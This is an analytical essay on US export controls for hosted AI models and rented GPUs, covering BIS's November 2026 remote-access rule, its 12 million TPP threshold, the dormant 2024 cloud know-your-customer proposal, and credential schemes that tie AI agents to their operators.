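Under the published rules and opinions, the AI company probably exports nothing to Singapore when it opens the logistics firm's account or answers an ordinary request about shipping routes. Export controls don't require it to know the nationality of the firm's employees. This could change if the model sent the firm controlled code or technology, or if the AI company knew that the firm was helping a weapons program.

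A letter like the one of 12 June would reverse most of the answers in the table. The table assumes that the firm also has a US subsidiary with an office in California, and that no sanctions or forbidden end uses are involved.

| Who uses the hosted model | License under the advisory opinions | License under a June-style letter |
|---|---|---|
| The firm in Singapore, through its agent | No | Yes |
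| A US permanent resident in the California office | No | No |
| A Singaporean citizen on a work visa in the California office | No | Yes |
| A US citizen who works for the subsidiary from Singapore | No | Probably |
| A shared agent in the California office, with users of several nationalities | No | Probably, if foreign staff use it |

The fourth case is uncertain because Lutnick's letter covered exports to any destination, while Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals. Read literally, the letter would also have required Anthropic to get a license to give an American abroad access.

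The conclusions of the advisory opinions would not change if the logistics firm had a Chinese parent. Under a letter like the one from June, the Singapore firm would need a license even without a Chinese parent, but the parent could greatly affect whether Commerce granted it.

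## Licenses for rented computing power

BIS's November 2026 rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", makes some chip licenses depend on who will use the chips over a network. Whether the logistics firm has a Chinese parent could therefore matter for the eight H100s its agent rented in Malaysia. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

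### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

Before the rule, companies based in China and their foreign subsidiaries needed a license to buy the most advanced AI chips, but it was unclear whether they needed one to rent the same chips in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as operators there built data centers to serve customers in China. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips to China, but companies that could apparently rent them legally had little reason to smuggle them.

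The November 2026 rule is a response to these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

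### The data center control

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data center that gives certain companies a large amount of computing power. It applies to AI chips under ECCN 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also applies to products that contain these chips but are classified under other entries, such as encryption hardware, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

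"Covered companies" here means companies that are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is. The group has 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A Singaporean firm is therefore covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but not merely because it has Chinese customers.

The license requirement applies when a data center provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads so that they work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. A software link between sites can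 be enough for them to count as linked.

The control applies to access "to or for" covered companies, which includes some indirect use. Holland & Knight quote a passage from the rule's preamble about a data center customer that is not a covered company but trains AI models for one or provides models to one. This could affect hosted models. Suppose the AI company in the running example rents chips in Singapore to answer the logistics firm's requests, and the firm has a Chinese parent. The AI company is then providing a model to a covered company, and some of the data center's capacity might count toward the threshold. Capacity at a data center in Texas would not count, because the control applies only to data centers abroad.

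To measure capacity, BIS could count all the chips the AI company rents in Singapore or only the share used to answer covered companies' requests. The second method seems fairer, but that share could change from minute to minute.

The control also continues after the chips are installed. If a data center in Malaysia starts with only local customers and later gives covered companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs authorization even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that the control has no exception for data centers run by US companies.

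BIS reviews applications case by case, and suppliers can't use license exceptions unless BIS allows them. They also can't rely on the usual rule that a foreign product with a small share of US content is outside the EAR. So a server company in Taiwan that puts controlled US-origin chips in its machines also has to consider the customers of the data center where those machines end up.

### What suppliers have to find out

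A chip supplier normally knows the data center that buys its servers but may know nothing about the data center's customers. Under Note 3 to the new control, a supplier that wants to show it did not know of a restricted use must obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.

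This inquiry is broader than the license requirement. A Thai company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder is not covered if its ultimate parent is in Thailand, but the supplier is still supposed to learn about the shareholder. National Law Review cites BIS's explanation that companies might otherwise avoid the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Holland & Knight reads the note as a possible sign that BIS will consider control as well as ownership when identifying the ultimate parent. A minority shareholder with special voting rights could then matter.

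If a data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This is difficult for data centers that rent out chips through marketplaces or resellers, because they may not know who the final customers are.

According to National Law Review, a supplier that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS authorization and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. A data center operator therefore can't easily claim that it didn't know about the control.

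### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's quotation of the rule.

It isn't clear which prohibition such a data center would break by continuing to operate, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify one. If the chips arrived years ago and the customers are still the same, there has been no new export and no change of use. The threat is probably more practical than legal, since a data center that ignores the deadline might no longer be able to buy American chips.

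Chips already on their way when the rule appeared could continue under the earlier rules if they arrived within 30 days.

The data center control excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online stores and video apps do. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and runs a chatbot at night doesn't qualify. Someone still has to report the arrangement to BIS.

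Few AI agents would qualify for the exclusion either. The definition leaves out systems designed or used to generate new content, and an agent normally generates text or commands at every step. A shopping agent that explains its suggestions in its own words would probably not qualify, even if it made the same suggestions as an ordinary recommender system.

### Licenses for particular countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. When it reviews applications, it considers each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS on enforcement, as well as US national security and foreign policy.

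This provision does not require a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the quantity and TPP of the products. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still has to comply with the separate control on access by covered companies.

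The law firms describe the treatment of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight reports a license requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster name only the other five countries. The descriptions probably differ because the Emirates belong to Country Group D:4, where BIS already required licenses for these chips, so only the exception would be new. According to Holland & Knight's description, having a US parent would not be enough to qualify for the exception.

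Both countries in the running example are on the list of five. A US supplier would need a license to sell the Malaysian data center eight more H100s today, unless the data center had a US parent. An in-country transfer can include a change of end user, and one could argue that the logistics firm becomes a new end user when its agent signs up to rent chips that are already there.

That reading would require a license for almost every new customer of a Malaysian-owned data center and make the 12 million TPP threshold nearly pointless in Malaysia, so BIS probably didn't intend it. The better reading is that the license for Malaysia applies to handing over the hardware, and that remote customers matter only under the controls on covered companies.

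### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review used figures like this to work out how much hardware would exceed the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
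|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The agent's eight H100s have a combined TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold. At the Vast.ai and AWS prices given earlier, renting 758 H100s would cost roughly $32,000 to $82,000 a day. A small company's agent is unlikely to spend that by accident, but a large company could easily afford it.

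WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. But that rule limited what suppliers could ship to a customer in a year, while the new threshold limits covered companies' access to computing power at a data center or group of linked data centers, including access to chips installed years ago.

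The threshold is also low compared with what it takes to train a leading model. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training. At 40 percent of peak, chips at the threshold would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and need about ten and a half years to complete the 10²⁶ operations at which the old control on model weights began.

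Chips totaling 12 million TPP can handle smaller training jobs. By the counting formula in that control, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which those chips could do in about eight months. They could fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of company data in about nine minutes, and the agent's eight H100s could do the same job in about 14 hours.

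Running models takes less computing power than training them. If eight H100s can hold a compressed model with a trillion parameters, a data center could run 94 copies for covered companies and stay under the threshold. Each copy could serve many agents at once. The control applies to large services that run or fine-tune models for covered companies, but a covered company could still run a large number of agents without anyone needing a license under section 744.24.

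### Would BIS add many agents together?

One agent that rents eight chips is far below the threshold, but a company could run a hundred such agents. BIS would probably count their rentals together if they used the same data center or linked data centers, because the threshold concerns the access that covered companies receive there, however many accounts, orders or agents they use to get it.

The total probably also combines access by different customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at the site. On that reading, 95 unrelated Chinese-owned firms with eight H100s each would together exceed the threshold. National Law Review refers to access by "a company", which could mean each customer has a separate total, but the text quoted by other lawyers uses the plural.

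The table applies the plural reading to agents that each rent eight H100s.

| Agents renting at the same time | TPP that counts at each site | Above the threshold? |
|---|---:|---|
| One agent of a firm with a Singaporean parent | 0 | No |
| One agent of a firm with a Chinese parent | 126,656 | No |
| 95 agents of the same Chinese-owned firm in one data center | 12,032,320 | Yes |
| 95 agents of different Chinese-owned firms in one data center | 12,032,320 | Yes |
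| 95 agents of the same Chinese-owned firm in 95 unlinked data centers | 126,656 | No |

In the last case, one firm has as much computing power as in the third case, but it's spread over enough sites that none passes the threshold. An agent looking for the cheapest chips on a marketplace might do this without meaning to avoid the threshold. Splitting computing power across sites works well for separate tasks, such as planning routes for different ports, but poorly for training one model, which requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data.

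The agents themselves might link the data centers, since software that distributes one job among 95 sites makes them work a little like a shared pool. BIS probably meant connections between the operators' own systems, because an operator can hardly know what a customer's agent is doing elsewhere. But the rule covers digital links, and BIS could argue that a marketplace that combines many hosts' chips into one cluster has linked them.

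TPP measures chips' speed and doesn't account for how long a customer uses them. If 95 agents take turns with the same eight H100s, covered companies never have access to more than 126,656 TPP at once. If each agent rents its own eight for the same hour, the total exceeds 12 million during that hour. A rule aimed at large training projects should arguably ignore that hour, but a threshold based on access could include it. BIS could settle whether it counts by specifying a period over which data centers should average access.

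A single small order can also take a data center over the threshold. Suppose covered companies already rent 750 H100s in the Malaysian data center, and the Chinese-owned logistics firm's agent orders eight more. The total becomes 758, which is just enough to cross the threshold. The order changes the use of the chips from unrestricted to restricted, and the operator may need authorization before it can start the servers.

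To prevent this, the operator would need to know who owns each customer and keep a running total. That's feasible for a data center with a few large tenants, but harder if agents can open an account and start a machine within a minute. A cautious operator might set aside a fixed number of chips for covered companies and customers it can't identify, or refuse them altogether. An agent could therefore face an ownership check even for a small rental that the threshold exempts.

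A data center with fewer than 758 H100s, and no chips more powerful than that, can't exceed the threshold by itself, so its operator has less reason to keep count unless the site is linked to others. An older control may still apply.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that tightened the chip controls from 17 November. One provision, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies understood this to stop them from selling the chips to such an entity, but not from selling them to a Malaysian data center that would rent them to that entity.

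In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS says the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which a covered company is the recipient or end user. According to Holland & Knight, BIS believes the control also applies when a covered company buys the chips directly or indirectly for use elsewhere, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. A primary user accounts for more than 50 percent of total compute. BIS says companies that violated the control under this reading should disclose it voluntarily.

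BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, because "for" is broader than "to". If a company builds a data center in Johor to serve one Chinese customer, most people would say it bought the chips for that customer. The purpose of the 2023 rule also supports this view, because BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting controlled chips through other countries.

The National Law Review objects that BIS is announcing a prohibition in 2026 and claiming that it has applied since 2023. The earlier rule didn't expressly mention renting computing power. BIS had also told cloud companies in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power was outside the EAR, and that opinion stayed on its website. A supplier that read both could reasonably have concluded that rentals were allowed. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about earlier data centers contestable.

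BIS could answer that the 2009 opinion was about whether the cloud provider exports something to its customer, while section 744.23 is about the shipment of chips to the data center. This removes the direct contradiction but doesn't explain how suppliers were supposed to work out a 50 percent limit that BIS apparently first announced in the 2026 preamble. The reading is plausible for a data center built for a single Chinese tenant, but much less plausible for one where several covered companies gradually became the main users.

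The two controls apply to different data centers. If a covered company rents 1,000 of a data center's 10,000 H100s, its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold, but the older control, as BIS reads it, doesn't apply because the company uses only 10 percent of the capacity. If the company instead rents 60 of 100 H100s, the older control applies because the company is the primary user, but the new one doesn't because 60 H100s provide less than a million TPP.

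The older control could affect the agent's order. Some owners on a rental marketplace may have only one eight-chip server. If the Chinese-owned logistics firm's agent rents the whole server, the firm is its exclusive remote user for the night. It would be strange to say the supplier shipped the server to Malaysia for a firm that found it online a year later. But BIS's 50 percent test has no apparent minimum size or period, so the owner of a small server might reasonably want clarification.

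Companies that have already sold to such data centers face a difficult choice about whether to disclose those sales to BIS. Disclosure may reduce the penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of sales that a court might find legal. Staying silent risks a larger penalty if BIS's interpretation of the rules prevails.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Some parts of the 2026 rule are easier to defend than others. BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the recipient will do with them, so barring a supplier from shipping chips to a data center with certain customers isn't a great departure. The EAR also treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which gives BIS an argument for controlling chips after they are installed.

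The difficulty is that a data center may change the use of its chips simply by signing a rental contract. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under ECRA, since it seems to regulate services provided by non-US companies as well as chip exports. BIS could reply that it still regulates only what happens to the chips. That reply is fairly strong when a data center takes on new customers, but weaker for the 90-day requirement, which applies to services that haven't changed.

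The critics' best evidence is BIS's own support for the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate version is S. 3519. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would expand BIS's power to regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under the EAR, and attributes the House's action partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers.

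The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

BIS's support for the bill is weaker evidence than it seems because the bill is broader than the rule. BIS may have thought it could already control shipments to foreign data centers but needed a new law to control remote access itself.

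The new control doesn't apply to chips installed in US data centers because they have never been exported, according to the National Law Review. A covered company that needs a thousand H100s could therefore rent them in Texas without triggering the control, while the same rental in Malaysia could require a license. An agent that chooses the location by price might pick either. The bill seems broad enough to cover both rentals, because chips in the United States are also subject to the EAR.

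### Security and industry arguments

The security argument for the rule is that a company can do most of the same things with rented chips as with its own. It can train a model in Malaysia, download the weights to China and end the rental. If the United States restricts chip sales because of what people can build with the chips, leaving rentals unrestricted undermines the restriction. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

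Renting out chips is arguably safer than selling them, though less so when the customer uses the chips to train models. A data center can cut off a tenant, cooperate with an investigation and keep the hardware out of the customer's hands, and a Chinese company that rents American chips stays dependent on them. Ending the rental stops a service that runs models on those chips, but it doesn't take back a trained model that the customer has already downloaded. A license could reflect this difference, for instance by allowing a covered company to run agents for its warehouse but not to train large models.

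Industry's main practical concern is the cost of compliance. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on suppliers, data centers and cloud companies. The diligence duties affect even data centers with no Chinese customers, because suppliers must ask about ownership to find out whether there are any. Supporters of the rule would answer that exempting companies that don't know of any Chinese customers would reward them for not asking. That justifies some checks on large tenants, but it is a much weaker reason to trace the owners of every firm that rents eight chips for a night.

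Companies may also worry that foreign data centers will buy chips from suppliers outside the United States. Their ability to do so depends on the quality and supply of the alternatives. BIS tried to limit one alternative in the same rule by tightening the conditions under which foreign factories can make advanced chips for designers it hasn't approved. But this makes the policy depend on controlling chip manufacturing as well as chip sales, and it also affects designers in friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and may face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

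People who want stronger controls can object that the 12 million TPP threshold is generous, since it allows months of serious training and a covered company can use several unlinked data centers. Lowering the threshold would cover more of this activity, but also many more ordinary rentals. Adding up each large customer's use across data centers would address the problem more directly, but data centers would have to share customer information with BIS or with one another, which the current rule doesn't require.

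## Know-your-customer checks at compute providers

A data center can't tell how much computing power it gives to Chinese-owned companies unless it knows who its customers are and who owns them. Finding this out is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking. The November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centers about their checks, but no US rule in force appears to require cloud companies in general to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, but it never took effect. The proposal details what an American provider would have to learn, and its drafters plainly had human customers in mind.

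### The January 2024 proposal

The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was based on two executive orders. President Trump's order of 19 January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to other rented servers before investigators catch up. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 added foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both orders used the emergency powers law behind most sanctions. Since that law can cover services, BIS didn't have to decide whether renting out a server counts as an export.

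The proposal covered US companies that offer infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including US resellers, but not their foreign subsidiaries. BIS defined IaaS as computing resources on which customers can run software they choose, and included free trials. An ordinary hosted model probably falls outside this definition because the customer only sends requests to a program the provider chose. A hosted agent service that gives each agent a computer on which to run its own code would come closer to meeting the definition.

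Before opening an account, a provider would have had to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. If all of them were US persons, the provider could stop there. From a foreign customer or owner, it had to collect:

- a name and address, the location from which the customer would use the service and, for a company, the place where it was organized and the names of its beneficial owners
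- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a digital wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, well enough to reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

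The know-your-customer proposal defined "foreign" more narrowly than the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do. It counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Singaporean engineer on a work visa in California would not have needed an identity check, even though the EAR treat the same engineer as a foreign person.

US providers would also have had to supervise their foreign resellers. They could have done business only with resellers that ran equivalent identity checks, and would have had ten days to give BIS a copy of a reseller's written program on request. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

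A provider had 15 days to file a separate report on a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber ...". The report had to identify the customer, estimate the number of training operations, and give the expected dates and type of chip. It also had to describe how the weights would be protected and any relevant security breaches in the past four years. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for a reportable model later, and suggested they might include an amount of training compute.

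A provider that ran a good program for detecting abuse could ask for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. In deciding, the Commerce Department would consider whether the provider shared data through an industry consortium and voluntarily helped investigators. This option might have suited services with many small customers better than collecting documents from each of them.

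### The proposal's status and the checks that exist now

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since, so it is probably dormant. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports and reseller checks. Trump's own 2021 order still appears to be in place, so Commerce could finish the basic identity rules without a new law. It would probably want new comments first, partly because the proposal is almost three years old and doesn't address customers that buy through AI agents.

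The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used chip licenses to require customer checks. Under its January 2026 policy on sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, case-by-case review of a license application depends partly on whether the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorized remote access. A Chinese cloud company that wants these chips may therefore have to show the US government how it checks its customers. American cloud companies have no comparable general duty when they rent out the same chips in the United States.

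The difference arises because BIS is deciding whether to let the chips leave the country and can set conditions. But American officials will struggle to verify a Chinese buyer's screening, and the buyer's own government may press it to admit a particular tenant. The screening condition is probably most useful as a ground for refusing the buyer's next application if something goes wrong.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that under the November 2026 rule, suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, but existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. So a data center in Malaysia may have to renegotiate its contract with a reseller before it can answer its chip supplier's questions.

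### Which customers should a provider check?

Trump's 2021 order called for providers to identify foreign customers however many servers they rented. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) instead proposed checks based on computing power, so that the government could see who was developing the most capable models. They published the proposal in the same month as Biden's order.

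Under the proposed scheme, the government and industry would first set a compute threshold high enough to exempt most customers, and adjust it over time. Providers would then get clear rules on which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. The government would build up the staff and expertise to design and enforce the scheme, and would work with other countries so that developers had less reason to train their models elsewhere.

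The compute threshold for customer checks has to change as hardware and training methods improve. If chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary businesses. If developers learn to train the same model with less compute, it will miss models it was meant to cover. The first change is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so raising it every year would not be a safe rule.

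*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and several co-authors, developed the idea further by describing compute providers as intermediaries that could secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules by cutting off access. It also argued that providers could learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data. Information that providers mostly have already can indicate whether the job is large-scale training or running a finished model, and how much compute it has used.

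Eight H100s running at full speed for 12 hours perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the logistics firm's agent could not have done more than that overnight. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is roughly 290,000 times larger, so the data center can rule one out from its billing records alone. If a customer instead ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the provider would have good reason to ask what the customer was building.

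Providers have disagreed with the government about how much they should have to find out about their customers. The i2Coalition, which represents companies that build and run the internet's infrastructure, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models when deciding whether to report. This is reasonable for facts that only the customer knows, such as what data it is using, but less so when the certification conflicts with the provider's billing records. For example, a customer that claims to be fine-tuning a small model but rents 10,000 chips for three months is either using far more computing power than it needs or giving a false certification.

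Billing records are much less informative about small rentals. An agent that rents eight chips for a night could get the same bill for planning shipping routes as for looking for flaws in other people's software. To tell which it did, the provider would usually have to inspect the customer's data, network traffic or programs, which most business customers would refuse to allow.

A compute threshold works better for overseeing training than for overseeing agents. Egan and Heim designed their threshold for developers of the most capable models, who have to rent or own thousands of chips. An agent that uses someone else's finished model can do harm with very few chips. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover many of these agents, but also many universities, small firms and hobbyists, and the provider would still not know what any of them was using the chips for.

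### The comparison with banks

Banks also have to identify customers and the people behind companies, and watch for suspicious activity. The comparison is useful, but banks have some advantages because they see the amount, date and recipient of each payment, which are often what an investigator needs. A compute provider sees how many chips a customer used and for how long, but the suspicious part may be what the job computes.

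Banks also have trouble finding out who owns their customers. American Banker reports that a final US rule permanently exempts domestic companies and US persons from reporting their beneficial owners to the government. Business groups had complained about the cost and the loss of privacy. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the banking industry had supported the reporting law because it made knowing their customers much easier for banks.

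Cloud companies would also have trouble verifying who owns their customers. The January 2024 proposal let a provider stop checking once it had established that a customer and its owners were US persons. But a foreign buyer can own an American company, so the provider would have to identify the owners, and without a reliable register it may have little more than the customer's word. Foreign registers vary, and a marketplace that opens accounts in a minute has less time to consult them than a bank considering a large loan.

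Identity checks can be useful even if they don't catch every criminal. False records can still help investigators connect one account with another, and a company that has given its real name has more to lose from misuse. Some of the 21 comments BIS received after it first asked about such a rule in 2021 argued that it would be ineffective because malicious actors know how to avoid identity checks. BIS also admitted in the later proposal that it lacked the data to put a precise value on the benefits. Modest checks are enough to provide the benefits described here, which don't show that collecting ever more documents would help in proportion.

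### When the orders come from software

The January 2024 proposal defined a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with a provider for an account. It defined an individual as a natural person, and its list of entities included partnerships, corporations and other organizations but not software. The logistics firm would therefore be the customer, and its agent would be a tool the firm used, like a purchasing program.

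Under that definition, the check comes too early to cover an agent's purchases. The provider examines the firm when it opens the account, but the agent may rent the chips months later. If nothing about the firm has changed, a second identity check would give the same result. To learn whether anyone at the firm meant to rent advanced chips, the provider would have to ask about the order.

Some of the data that BIS wanted would also be less informative when the customer uses an AI agent. IP addresses normally help to show where a customer is. But if a firm in Singapore runs its agent on a rented server in Tokyo while its staff are asleep, the provider would record Tokyo each time. An investigator could still use the record, but mainly to find the server's owner.

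Monitoring has a similar difficulty, because alerts based on how people behave would flag many harmless agents. A bank or cloud company might reasonably worry if a customer that had never rented a GPU suddenly ordered eight at 2 am from an unfamiliar address, but for an agent this may be normal. A provider that loosened its alerts to avoid these false alarms would also miss some stolen accounts.

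The proposal defined an account as a "formal business relationship" in which the provider records the details of transactions. An agent that pays a server once from a digital wallet, using a payment protocol such as x402 and no login, may not have one. BIS clearly expected some customers to pay from wallets, since it listed wallet addresses among the data to collect, but it also wanted a name, address and telephone number. A new version of the rule would have to state whether a single payment creates an account.

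It is also unclear how the rule would apply to services that let agents open accounts with several providers. Cloudflare, for example, relies on Stripe to identify the user. The proposal gave providers some choice in how to verify a foreign customer, so a well-documented check by a payment company might have been enough. However, Stripe may have checked only that a person can pay, while BIS also wanted the names of the people who own or control the business. The provider would need to know which of these its partner had checked.

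Small orders at many providers are harder to deal with, because every provider's check can work as intended without anyone seeing the total. Ten providers may each rent eight chips to a known customer, and none may have a reason to report anything.

Resellers leave another gap. The January 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to identify their own customers, but it is less clear how far down a chain of resellers that duty went. The duty also applied only to resellers of infrastructure. If a software company rents chips and uses them to sell finished reports or answers from a model, its users aren't renting infrastructure, so the cloud company would ordinarily identify only the software company.

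The November 2026 rule partly covers this case because it also counts some indirect use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But a data center can learn about indirect use only from the customer in between, which may treat its client list as a trade secret and may deal only with its clients' agents.

### Tying an agent to its operator

Proposals to close these gaps would attach more information to the agent's order. The simplest is an agent identifier, a stable label that an agent presents whenever it deals with a provider. The provider could then record which agent placed each order and suspend a faulty agent without closing the firm's whole account. If several providers used the same system of labels, investigators could also follow one agent across them.

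An identifier's reliability depends on the body that issues it. If anyone can create a new label for free, an operator can discard one with a bad record. It's also unclear when an agent becomes a different agent. The logistics firm might change the model, rewrite the instructions or run 50 copies at once. If the label stayed the same through these changes, a provider could learn little from it about what to expect.

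Delegated credentials go further, because they connect the agent to a person or company whose identity someone has checked. They use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. They could work in three steps:

1. A bank, payment company or specialized identity service checks the logistics firm and issues it a signed credential.
2. The firm signs a second credential for its agent, stating what the agent may buy, where, for how long and at what cost.
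3. The agent sends both credentials with its order, and the data center checks the signatures, compares the order with the limits and confirms that neither credential has been cancelled.

From the credential, the data center can tell which firm authorized the agent, even if it has never dealt with the firm before. Unlike an ordinary access key, the credential can also show a new seller what the firm allowed. If the firm permitted up to four chips in Singapore until Friday, a data center in Malaysia would know to reject the agent's order for eight.

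This doesn't settle whether the order was wise or lawful. Many firms would probably sign very broad permissions, because narrow ones cause interruptions. Someone can steal a credential. The first check can also go out of date when the firm changes owners, so credentials need an expiry date or a way for providers to confirm that the facts are still true.

Spending limits are already common, but they match the export rules poorly. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s would just exceed. At Vast.ai's price of $1.74 per chip-hour, renting that many for one hour would cost about $1,320, if one data center had them available. An agent with a $1,500 budget could therefore exceed the threshold briefly, while one with a $10,000 budget might run eight chips for a month and stay far below it. A limit on the number of chips an agent can rent at once would match the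 rule much better, and a cloud provider could enforce it as easily as a spending limit.

Shared reporting would deal with customers who spread their orders over many providers. Each provider could report each verified customer's compute use to a common body, which would add up the customer's use across providers and raise an alert when the total passed a threshold. This only works if providers can recognize the same customer, so it would probably need delegated credentials or some other common identity first.

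The January 2024 proposal contained a limited version of this idea. BIS wanted an industry consortium to develop ways for providers to analyze data together without revealing more than necessary about individual customers, and to help smaller providers use these methods. But the consortium was meant to detect cyberattacks. Using it to add up every customer's computing power would go further, because it would collect information about customers nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

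Of these remedies, delegated credentials with a limit on chips seem the best place to start. The firm gets protection from surprise bills in return for its trouble, and the provider only has to check an order, not investigate a customer. Shared reporting is more intrusive. It may be justified for very large customers, but the case for it is weak for firms that rent a few chips.

### Cost, privacy and competition

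BIS estimated that the January 2024 proposal would cost US companies a total of about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell IaaS. It assumed 25 affected providers for the lower figure and added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers for the upper one, though most of them probably don't resell cloud servers. The estimated annual cost per company is roughly $11,000 to $93,000.

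The Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that an employee would take about 20 minutes to identify and verify each customer, at a cost of $39. That is small compared with the bill of a firm that rents servers all year, but it is almost three times the $14 that eight H100s cost for an hour at Vast.ai's price. A provider that sells short rentals to agents would have to automate the check, spread its cost over many orders or give up some of the business.

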